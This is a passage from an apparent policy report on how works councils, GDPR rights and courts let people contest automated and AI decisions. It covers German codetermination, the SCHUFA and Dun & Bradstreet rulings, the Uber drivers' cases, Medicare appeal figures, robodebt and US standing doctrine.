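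A Hamburg council might be better placed to negotiate over the app, because the managers who use it are in Hamburg. But couriers who rarely meet their representatives will find it harder to tell them what is going wrong, or to vote them out. Unlike Lieferando's employees, self-employed gig workers cannot elect a works council, and some have filed data protection claims or audited their own pay instead.

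### Dutch judges and American strikes

Works councils in the Netherlands have a similar power, but the way to override it is different. Under article 27 of the Works Councils Act, an employer needs the council's consent for any system suitable for monitoring employees' attendance, behaviour or performance. It also needs consent for its rules on handling employees' personal data, the subject that the court in Hesse kept out of conciliation. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission, which the judge may grant only if the refusal was unreasonable or if weighty business or social reasons require the decision. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council has a month to declare the decision void.

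Aydin's council would have a somewhat stronger position if the Leipzig call centre were in Utrecht. A German committee looks for a fair settlement, so if the employer's plan and the council's objection were both reasonable, each side would probably get something. A Dutch judge normally upholds a council's reasonable refusal unless the employer's need is weighty. But the German procedure is better at producing detailed rules, because a committee can rewrite the conditions of use, while the Dutch judge mainly decides whether the employer may carry out its plan.

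American law does not provide for works councils of this kind. Employees can form a union, which has a right to bargain over working conditions, but if talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may generally impose its final offer. Workers have a veto over AI only where a union has won one in a contract, usually because it could strike. After the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, film and television companies agreed in a new contract that they could not require a writer to use AI software, that they must tell writers when material they hand over comes from AI, and that such material would not count as a writer's work in deciding credit. The contract gave each writer a right to refuse to use AI in her own work, which no committee can override. This is a narrower power than a council has, and the contract did not forbid studios to use AI.

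The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, with automation as one of the main issues. The resulting contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and equipment and ties partly automated cranes to staffing guarantees. The dockworkers could win this because a closed port costs shippers a great deal within days. Few occupations have as much power, and only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

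German works councils may not strike, because the Works Constitution Act forbids industrial action between an employer and a works council. Instead of striking, as dockworkers do, they use a procedure that works as well for a nine-member council in a call centre as for one in a port. A contract veto, by contrast, lasts only if the union is strong enough to keep it at the next negotiation. Contract vetoes are usually meant to protect jobs and pay, so they don't show whether the technology was faulty, and dockworkers may want to stop a container crane that works perfectly.

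### How councils use their powers

The best recent figures on what German works councils do about AI come from a telephone survey by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) covers 440 companies surveyed in 2025. In 233 of them, the researchers also interviewed a member of the works council, usually the chair. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees, and they came from manufacturing, energy and services likely to use AI. The results therefore describe codetermination only in companies with works councils, in fairly favourable conditions.

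Of the council members, 53 per cent said their council took part in introducing new technology, 44 per cent in monitoring its use, and 35 per cent in planning it. These questions were about new technology in general. The low figure for planning matters most, because section 90 gives every council a right to information at that stage and the important design decisions are made then. It doesn't prove that two thirds of employers broke the law, because an employer might send the documents, hold one meeting and carry on, and the council would rightly say it had not been involved. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack speak of two worlds of codetermination. Management routinely works with the council in about half the companies, while councils in the rest have to fight even for their legal rights.

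Councils have become better informed, though many still know little:

| In companies whose councils answered | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| Had used the right to an expert at the employer's expense | 16% | 17% |
| Had done nothing to build up knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
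| Disagreed with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

Councils' use of the expert right has hardly spread, although AI has. One reason may be that the law presumes a need for an expert only when the system is AI, as the last row of the table shows. An employer who calls a scoring tool "ordinary statistics" may therefore avoid paying for an expert, or at least avoid an automatic duty to pay. Some councils may not need one, for instance where the company uses AI only to filter spam. But council members also said that access to outside advice on AI had got worse, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suspect a shortage of advisers who understand particular applications. Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils do their best but will need standards that apply beyond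 the single company. It would be wasteful for 500 councils each to hire an expert to examine the same software.

The clearest change is in the number of companies with a specific works agreement on AI, which rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The rise was not only due to a change in which companies were surveyed, since the number also rose from 2 to 12 among those that took part both times. Still, the 31 are a small minority of the companies, 62 per cent of which were using AI in regular operation. The survey also did not examine the content of the agreements. An agreement might forbid individual scores, or it might only bar staff from pasting customers' names into a chatbot.

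Case studies show that a strong council can win real limits. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared call centre work at a German and a Norwegian telecommunications company. In both, workers' representatives had negotiated agreements that protected employees' privacy and restricted how managers could use monitoring data. The German representatives could rely on codetermination to do this. Both companies had well-organised workforces, so the cases are better evidence of what is possible under section 87 than of what usually happens.

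*Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, by Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, provides larger-scale evidence. It links German employment records to data on which plants had installed robots and which had works councils. When a plant introduced robots, existing workers were more likely to keep their jobs if it had a council, and the difference was large for workers whose tasks a robot could take over. The advantage largely disappeared where labour was scarce, presumably because employers there wanted to keep their workers anyway. Plants with councils differ from others in many ways, so the councils may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern suggests that councils influence who loses out from a new technology more than whether plants adopt it.

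Research on codetermination as a whole is more sobering. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed studies of works councils and of workers' seats on company boards. They found no effects or small positive ones on workers and firms, with room for moderate gains in productivity, wages and job security. Their own comparison of countries before and after reforms found no effect on the wider economy or on the quality of industrial relations. They give three possible reasons:

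- The laws give workers little actual authority.
- Countries with such laws already had a lot of informal cooperation between workers and managers, so a formal right added little.
- Unions and collective bargaining may do much of the same work.

How far this applies to AI depends on which reason is right. The first is less convincing for a scoring tool than for a factory closure, because the employer needs the council's consent to use the tool, whereas the council can mostly just negotiate the timing and compensation of a closure. The second fits the Weizenbaum survey well. In the cooperative half of companies, managers might consult the council without a legal duty, and in the other half the duty has not made them willing to. Wages and productivity are also crude measures of what workers gain. If Aydin's council stopped managers from seeing her individual score, she would benefit a good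 deal even if neither changed.

The review is also evidence against the common fear that works councils regularly block useful technology. If they did, productivity studies should show some damage, and on the whole they do not. In the Weizenbaum survey, where every company had a works council, the share of companies using AI regularly rose from 50 to 62 per cent in a single year. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the share would have risen faster without councils.

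### Volkswagen and Siemens

Employers have reason to win over a council that can delay an expensive project. German law tries to prevent this with protections that Wexmoor's advisory board lacked. Employees elect the council by secret ballot, normally every four years, so management cannot appoint or drop its members. An employer may not dismiss a member with ordinary notice during the term or for a year afterwards, and needs the council's or a court's consent to dismiss one for serious misconduct. It must also pay the council's necessary costs. Section 78 forbids anyone to obstruct members, or to disadvantage or favour them because of their office.

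These rules did not stop Volkswagen. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, the carmaker secretly paid Klaus Volkert, the chair of its works council, special bonuses of almost €2 million, and also paid for private trips and other pleasures. Peter Hartz, the personnel director who approved the bonuses, received a two-year suspended sentence in 2007. A year later, a court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison. The trials established that the payments were made, but nobody could show which decisions Volkert would have made differently without the money, so the affair would probably not meet the requirement in Carpenter and Moss's test that policy shifted. Even so, Volkswagen's workers could no longer tell whether their chair had made a concession for their benefit or his own.

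Between 2001 and 2006, Siemens secretly paid more than €30 million to Wilhelm Schelsky, the head of an employees' association called AUB, which ran candidates against the metalworkers' union IG Metall in works council elections. In 2008 a court sentenced Schelsky to four and a half years in prison. The case complicates Ayres and Braithwaite's hope that competition between groups would keep representatives honest. The votes were real and the ballots secret, but many voters did not know that their employer had financed one side.

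Both affairs came to light and ended in criminal convictions, so the law had some effect, but it protects councils better against threats than against rewards. The council's chair would know at once if the Leipzig call centre tried to sack her or cut off the council's budget, and she could go to court. But she would have good reason to keep quiet about a generous bonus, and her colleagues could not object to a payment they didn't know about. Publishing council members' pay, and who funds the groups that put up candidates, would address this more directly than another rule against favours.

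Management probably influences a council's view of AI more often through information than through money. Only 37 per cent of the council members in the Weizenbaum survey felt that management had told them enough, and 26 per cent of councils had relied on training inside the company for some of their knowledge. A council that learns about a scoring tool mainly from the people who want to buy it may approve it in good faith. This also makes the survey's cooperative half hard to interpret. Good relations may mean that management listens or that the council has stopped asking difficult questions, and the chair would give an interviewer much the same answers in either case.

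An employer can also change who is entitled to vote. The couriers' general works council says that Lieferando planned to move 2,000 jobs to subcontractors and to people who were self-employed only on paper. A company may have reasons for such a plan that are unrelated to the councils, but workers who leave its payroll lose their vote for its council, even if its app still directs their work.

### The dispute over reform

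The EU's AI Act has added little to works councils' powers. Covington's July 2026 list of rights that may apply to an AI project has 14 entries. Only one comes from the AI Act, a duty to inform workers' representatives about high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed it. Germany's implementing bill, which the cabinet approved in February 2026, does not go further. It makes the Federal Network Agency the main enforcer of the Act but gives works councils no power to inspect a system or switch one off. A council can complain to the agency, as anyone else can, but to stop a tool it still has to rely on the Works Constitution Act.

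Employers want to change that act. In September 2026 the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) published a list of demands, summarised in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The BDA wants employers to be allowed to decide provisionally in particularly urgent cases, without the council's consent or a ruling from the conciliation committee. It also wants smaller councils, electronic elections and deadlines for negotiations. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that jobs are also at stake when companies lose orders and digital projects drag on.

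Employers' lawyers also say that the courts have stretched section 87 far beyond its purpose. Luther, a German law firm, complains that in practice every piece of software now counts as a monitoring device, and that some councils obstruct projects just to exercise their rights. A rule that covers spreadsheets does give councils a lot of bargaining power, including over matters unrelated to surveillance. Individual companies have also lobbied for changes. Lieferando asked for faster and more flexible procedures in *Betriebsverfassungsgesetz modernisieren und an das digitale Zeitalter anpassen* (2024), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public record of lobbying.

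IG Metall rejected the proposals the next day. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*, its board member André Arenz promised "bitter resistance" to anyone who treats councils as a nuisance. He argued that companies with codetermination do better work and are better prepared for the future, and that councils stop managers from deciding alone at employees' expense. The union agrees that the act needs modernising and elections should be simpler, but it wants codetermination to grow. Arenz's claim about performance goes further than the evidence, since Jäger, Noy and Schoefer found small effects at best.

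The proposals differ in how much bargaining power they would take from the council. A deadline would shorten the wait but keep the tool off in the meantime. In the Leipzig example, requiring the committee to decide within two months would reduce the employer's cost of waiting from €180,000 to €60,000, so the council would still have something to bargain with. A provisional right to go ahead would reduce that cost to zero. Management could run the tool from the first day and would have little reason to hurry, while Aydin waited for the committee's decision, perhaps without her bonus.

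Section 100 of Germany's Works Constitution Act already lets an employer urgently fill a post before the works council has agreed. If the council disputes the urgency, the employer must go to the labour court within three days or withdraw the measure. A similar rule for technology would depend largely on what counts as urgent. It could work for a security update that cannot wait until Monday. It would be much harder to justify for a tool that scores call centre agents, because the scoring can wait, and it is easier to prevent an agent from losing a bonus than to recover it later.

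The governing coalition wants employers to introduce AI more easily and quickly while respecting codetermination. Covington reports that the coalition expected employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), a news report from December, describes a joint position of the employers' confederation BDA and the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) on the opportunities AI offers the economy, but the two could not agree on the role of codetermination.

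## What can one person achieve by contesting an automated decision?

Works councils represent employees, but borrowers, tenants and welfare applicants usually have to act alone. Their main legal tool in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives everyone rights against organisations that use data about them, and people can start to exercise most of these rights by email.

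### A refused loan

Suppose Tomasz Wilk, a self-employed electrician in Antwerp, applies online for a €9,000 loan to buy a van. The bank's website refuses him within eight seconds. A credit agency has given him a score of 430 out of 1,000, and the bank's software rejects anyone below 450.

Wilk begins with an access request. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the bank and the agency must each send him a copy of the data they hold about him, normally free of charge and within a month. If either made an automated decision about him, it must also give him "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences, under Article 15(1)(h). The agency's reply lists an unpaid telephone bill of €140. Wilk paid it in March, but the telephone company never reported the payment.

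Wilk's options depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The refusal is clearly significant, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Whether a decision is "solely" automated can be harder to settle. It still is if a clerk just clicks "confirm" on every rejection. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Nobody at the bank looked at Wilk's application, so Article 22 applies.

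The bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with Wilk, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if Wilk has explicitly consented. It would probably say that it cannot offer small loans this quickly and cheaply otherwise. Wilk could answer that banks lent money for centuries without software. If no exception applies, the decision is unlawful. If the bank can rely on the contract or on consent, Wilk can still give his side, contest the result and demand that a person reconsider it.

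Wilk sends both companies his receipt. The agency raises his score to 470, and a bank employee approves the loan. If she had refused, he could have complained to the Belgian data protection authority for free, or gone to court, where he could also have claimed compensation for any damage. But the GDPR entitles him to a reconsideration, not to a loan, and his success changes nothing for the next applicant.

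### What the Court of Justice added

A credit agency could once simply tell people like Wilk that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, said this to a woman whom a lender had turned down. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but called the details a trade secret.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal properly, since the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency, which does, doesn't make the decision. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

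The same reasoning could cover companies that score tenants, job applicants or suspected fraudsters for others. It would also help Nadia Brandt, the welfare applicant in Wexmoor, if her city were in the EU. The welfare office could argue that a human is involved because a caseworker investigates her. But the caseworker must investigate every applicant who scores above 70, so the score alone determines that Brandt waits. A court would still have to find that six weeks without income affects her significantly enough, and legislators could pass a law authorising the tool.

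In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of her data it used and how it used them to reach the result. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation. Telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough. A sentence such as "with the telephone bill marked as paid, your score would have been 470" would explain Wilk's result much better than forty pages of statistics.

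The ruling also took the final decision about trade secrets away from the company. A company that wants to withhold something must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much she may see. National law may not replace this case-by-case weighing with a general rule against disclosing trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did. The individual may have to wait a long time for a decision. The woman in the SCHUFA case asked for her information in 2018, more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled, and the German court then still had to apply that judgment.

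### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had applied the same articles in April 2023, in three cases that Uber and Ola drivers brought with help from a union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. The companies had their European headquarters in Amsterdam, so drivers from Britain and Portugal could sue there.

One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than a formality, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. It therefore treated the closures as automated decisions. In the other two cases, the court ordered Uber and Ola to reveal more about how their systems allocated rides and set pay, and about their profiles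 of drivers, including Ola's score for the probability of fraud. The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets and help cheats, but the court found that they had not justified withholding so much.

In October 2023 an Amsterdam judge ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still had not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers. A handful of drivers had held Uber to account for its software, but they needed an organisation's support and about three years in court, and they mainly won information.

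### Which rights apply in late 2026

Several newer laws offer rights like those in the GDPR, but they cover different decisions.

| Law | Decisions covered | What a person can demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Meaningful information and, in most cases, human review | In force, with changes under negotiation |
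| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system, even if a human makes them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably of little use before December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decisions that automated systems take or support about people who work through platforms | An explanation, and human review with an answer within two weeks | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
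| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | New rules in force since February 2026 |
| Colorado's act on automated decisions | Adverse outcomes in areas such as credit, jobs and public benefits | Correction of false data and meaningful human review | Applies from January 2027 |

For deployers, the most important difference is which decisions each law covers. A bank can avoid Article 22 by having an employee consider each application properly, even if she nearly always follows the score. It cannot avoid Article 86 of the AI Act this way, because that right also covers decisions a human makes using the system. However, Article 86 provides only an explanation, not human review. It has formally applied since August 2026, because it is not in the part of the Act that the EU postponed.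 But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that it does not have to explain any decisions until then.

The Platform Work Directive offers the strongest protection. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive also covers self-employed couriers, who cannot elect a works council. But a directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so couriers in a country that missed the December deadline generally cannot invoke it against their platform.

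Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its rule. The old one, kept from the GDPR, prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new one allows them for most purposes as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can also define what counts as meaningful human involvement. If Wilk lived in Leeds, he could still get a person to look at his telephone bill, but he could no longer argue that the bank had no right to automate the decision. Most people who contest a decision lose little from this change because they want a different result, but it hurts those who object to the system itself.

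From January, Wilk could ask for human review in Colorado, but he would depend on the attorney general to enforce this right. American federal law already requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used AI.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The draft replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In Naranjo and Day's *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, the campaign group Liberties warned that people would find it harder to object to automated decisions about matters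 such as job applications.

The two wordings forbid much the same decisions, since "only where" a condition holds and "not unless" it holds mean the same thing. A clause about contracts would change more, because it provided that automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. That would defeat Wilk's point about the history of banking.

The member states resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, restores the "right not to be subject" and keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) regrets that the clause about contracts survives only in the preamble, which can influence courts but does not bind them. Barczentewicz thinks data protection authorities already read the GDPR too strictly, and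 also notes that the Council would ask their joint board to specify the criteria for decisions under Article 22.

Changes to the access request could matter more to most people, because they can't contest a decision without information about it. At present a person needs no reason to make a request, but the Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his records even to prepare a malpractice claim against his dentist. Uber's drivers also wanted their data for disputes about pay and dismissal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

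The Council's May text is narrower. A company would have to show that the person had an abusive intention, for instance that he offered to withdraw the request in return for money. But the text also counts a request as abusive if its purpose is "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer might try to use this against a dismissed driver who is collecting evidence.

The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it may differ from the May wording. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the position would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, though the Council's announcement did not make clear how much easier. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and expects the European Parliament to settle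 its own position in February 2027. The Parliament's two lead committees published a joint draft in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. The joint draft is not the Parliament's position, and members have since proposed many changes. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy in its *Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies as the Court of Justice interpreted it.

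### How many people appeal, and how many win

No authority counts how often people in the EU invoke Article 22. The best figures on contesting decisions come from Medicare Advantage, the private health insurance plans that the US government funds, mainly for people over 65. Doctors must get the insurer's approval in advance for many treatments. In January 2026, the health research organisation KFF published figures for 2024 based on insurers' reports to the government. Insurers decided nearly 53 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them, fully or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7 per cent of these appeals. The rates were almost the same in 2023, so the high success rate has not led many more people to appeal.

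These figures do not show which refusals involved AI, because insurers do not have to report it, but some insurers certainly use software in the process. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay, such as nursing home care, rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. Patients' families have sued over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care, and allege that more than 90 per cent of the refusals based on it are overturned on appeal. UnitedHealth replies that the program guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. The 80.7 per cent measures how often insurers reverse themselves, so it would be wrong to quote it as the error rate of an AI system.

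In the insurance plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's marketplace, KFF found that patients appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023 and that insurers reversed 44 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. On social media, automated systems make a large share of the decisions to remove posts or restrict accounts. EU law requires platforms to let users complain, and by early 2026 the European Commission had counted about 165 million complaints, of which roughly 30 per cent, or about 50 million, succeeded. Platforms make billions of such decisions a year. Complaining to a platform takes a few clicks, whereas appealing to an insurer may require a doctor's letter, and the patient may be seriously ill.

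### Why most errors can survive

By a rough calculation from the Medicare Advantage figures, people appealed against about 470,000 of 4.1 million refusals (11.5 per cent). Insurers reversed about 380,000 of those (80.7 per cent), or one in eleven of all refusals. The 3.6 million refusals that nobody contested also contained errors, but the number depends on how many of them insurers would have reversed on appeal.

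| Share of uncontested refusals that were wrong | Errors left standing | Share of all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 181,000 | 68% |
| 13% | 472,000 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.8 million | 17% |
| 80.7% | 2.9 million | 12% |

The last row assumes that uncontested refusals were wrong as often as contested ones, which is unlikely, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The second row uses the best outside evidence. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of refusals from 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. The sample is old, and the inspector general's test for an error is stricter than an insurer's test for reversing a refusal, since insurers also reverse refusals when a doctor supplies a missing document. On these figures, appeals correct slightly less than half of the errors.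 They correct more than half only if fewer than about one in ten uncontested refusals was wrong.

Appeals on this scale also give the insurer little reason to make better decisions. Suppose it saves $1,000 with each wrongful refusal but pays for the treatment whenever somebody appeals. If 11.5 per cent appeal, it keeps an average of $885 per refusal. Wrongful refusals would become unprofitable only if each successful appeal cost it about $7,700 on top of the treatment. Handling an appeal costs far less than that, and the insurer normally pays only for the care it should have approved.

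The uncontested errors are not spread evenly either. Wilk keeps his receipts and writes a clear letter. Someone who reads the bank's language poorly, or is too ill to open the post, is more likely to accept a wrong decision, so a right that people must exercise themselves helps them least.

### What the deployer still controls

An individual right to contest a decision is in one respect harder for a deployer to capture than a works council or an advisory board, because it has no members to appoint or flatter and no board to abolish. But the deployer normally still controls three of the things that decide whether a challenge succeeds.

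The deployer writes the explanation, so it can choose what to leave out. Suppose any of three changes would have lifted Wilk's score above 450: a paid telephone bill, another €300 of income a month, or an address two streets away in a different postcode. The agency could tell him about the bill and omit the postcode. Its explanation would be true and useful to him, but it would hide the fact most likely to interest his neighbours. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan described in 2020 how whoever chooses which factors to mention has a good deal of power over what people learn and do. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* makes omissions riskier because an authority or court may examine the full calculation, but only if somebody suspects that something is missing.

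The deployer usually also employs the reviewer. This matters less than one might expect, at least in Medicare Advantage, where the insurers' own staff reverse most of the refusals that patients appeal. But a company can reverse decisions for the few people who complain without making its first decisions any more carefully. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, a useful safeguard requires it to send the file to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Under the GDPR, Wilk would have to start again with a complaint to the data protection authority, which may not have the staff to pursue it. By noyb's count, only 1.3 per cent of cases before the EU's data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, though an authority can also get a company to correct its data without fining it.

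Lastly, the deployer can settle. In a 1974 article, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out that organisations that go to court repeatedly can think about future cases, while most individuals care only about their own. If a bank expects to lose against Wilk, it can give him his loan and avoid a judgment that others could cite. Wilk has good reason to accept, because he needs the van. The bank can then go to court against a claimant with a weaker case.

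### Do many small challenges add up?

Defenders of individual rights can reasonably reply that each challenge leaves a record, and enough of them should reveal a fault in the system, even if each person only wanted their own money back. Sometimes a single challenge is enough, as in the SCHUFA case, where one woman changed the law for everyone in the EU who is scored by a credit agency.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme is the best evidence against relying on individuals to contest automated decisions. From 2016, the welfare department compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their yearly income from the tax office, and its software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job seemed to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income.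 The system then issued demands for repayment of the benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but as with a scoring tool, people received a letter with a result and little explanation.

Many of them appealed to a tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in further cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so only the department could see all of them. If the department had appealed, a higher division would have decided in public. Instead, the department accepted its defeats, cancelled or recalculated the individual debts and went on sending letters to everyone else. Although the appeals had identified the fault, the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling and made unlawful demands on over 400,000 people. The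 government conceded that the method was unlawful only when a case in the federal court forced it to.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that outsiders may need to see many cases before they notice a problem. From 2014 the tax authority stopped the payments of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Many of the parents went to Eva González Pérez, a lawyer married to the agency's owner. A single family's file would have looked like an ordinary dispute about missing documents, but she had dozens with the same unexplained accusation. She took them to the national ombudsman, who criticised the tax authority in 2017, and the affair brought down the government in January 2021. The tax authority also used a risk-scoring model that took account of nationality, but these families had come under suspicion through an investigation of their agency. Without that shared agency,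 they might have gone to different lawyers, and nobody would have seen more than a few of the cases.

Even a complete collection of appeals can mislead about whether a tool is unfair to a group. Suppose 100 flagged applicants in Wexmoor appeal and 60 of them have moved house recently, although recent movers make up only 40 per cent of those flagged. The tool may be unfair to recent movers. Or they may have had more reason to appeal because they needed the money for a deposit, or a tenants' association may have told them how. To find out, somebody also has to look at the flagged applicants who did not appeal. Affected people can pool the answers to their access requests to do this, as some drivers have done to audit their pay, but a deployer already has the records of everyone flagged.

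Michigan shows what can happen when a deployer has to review its past decisions. Between 2013 and 2015 the state used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, often without any human check, and demanded penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. People had 30 days to appeal, but many notices went to online accounts they no longer used. Under pressure from a lawsuit and a member of Congress, the state re-examined all 22,427 cases from those years in which the computer alone had found fraud. It withdrew the accusation in 93 per cent of them, including cases where the person had never appealed.

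## When can affected people ask a court to stop a system?

Michigan reviewed its fraud accusations partly because people had sued. A court can also order a deployer to switch a system off, strike down the rule that authorises it, or award damages and leave it running. If waiting would cause serious harm, a judge can halt the system within days by issuing a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case.

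A claimant needs both standing, which means being the right person to bring the claim, and a ground, which is a legal rule that the deployer has broken. Nadia Brandt might have an excellent ground against Wexmoor's welfare office and still lose at the outset because the judge thinks she lacks standing. A German works council seldom has this problem, because its right to agree to monitoring technology gives it both standing and a ground.

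### Concrete harm in American courts

In an American federal court, the claimant must show an injury that is concrete, personal to her, and either actual or imminent. She must also show that the defendant's conduct is the cause and that the order she wants would probably remedy the injury.

The leading case on what "concrete" means concerned an automated system. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American firms may not do business. TransUnion, a credit agency, had used software that compared first and last names but not dates of birth, so it flagged many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

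In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed only some of the people with a false alert in their TransUnion files to claim damages for it. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to potential creditors. The court compared their harm to defamation and accepted that they had standing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) explains. No creditor had seen the alerts about the other 6,332 during the period in question. By five votes to four, the court held that they could not claim damages for the inaccurate files because a risk that never materialised was not a concrete injury, even though Congress had given consumers a right to accurate files.

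If Wexmoor were in the United States, the 2,000 applicants whom the tool flags each year could show six weeks of lost income. The 8,000 with low scores would probably lack standing, like the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez, unless they could show some other harm, such as an invasion of privacy.

Even Brandt might be unable to stop the tool. A risk of future harm can justify an injunction if it is imminent and substantial, but a past injury does not prove such a risk. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked unconscious could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Brandt would have to show that she will probably apply again and that the tool will probably flag her again. An applicant still waiting for her money has a better claim to an injunction,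 but her wait may end before a judge hears the case. American courts have exceptions for such short-lived harms and for group claims, so this obstacle does not always defeat the claim.

These limits bind only federal courts. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent in *TransUnion* that state courts might still hear the claims the majority turned away.

### Associations in European courts

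European law often lets an organisation sue without finding an injured person first. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, Tomasz Wilk could ask a nonprofit that works on data protection to complain or sue for him. Under Article 80(2), each country decides whether to let such organisations act without anyone's request. In 2022, ruling on a case that German consumer organisations had brought against Facebook's owner, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an organisation acting this way must show that the data processing could affect the rights of identifiable people, but need not name an affected individual or prove that anyone's rights were infringed. The organisation cannot claim compensation for people who have not authorised it.

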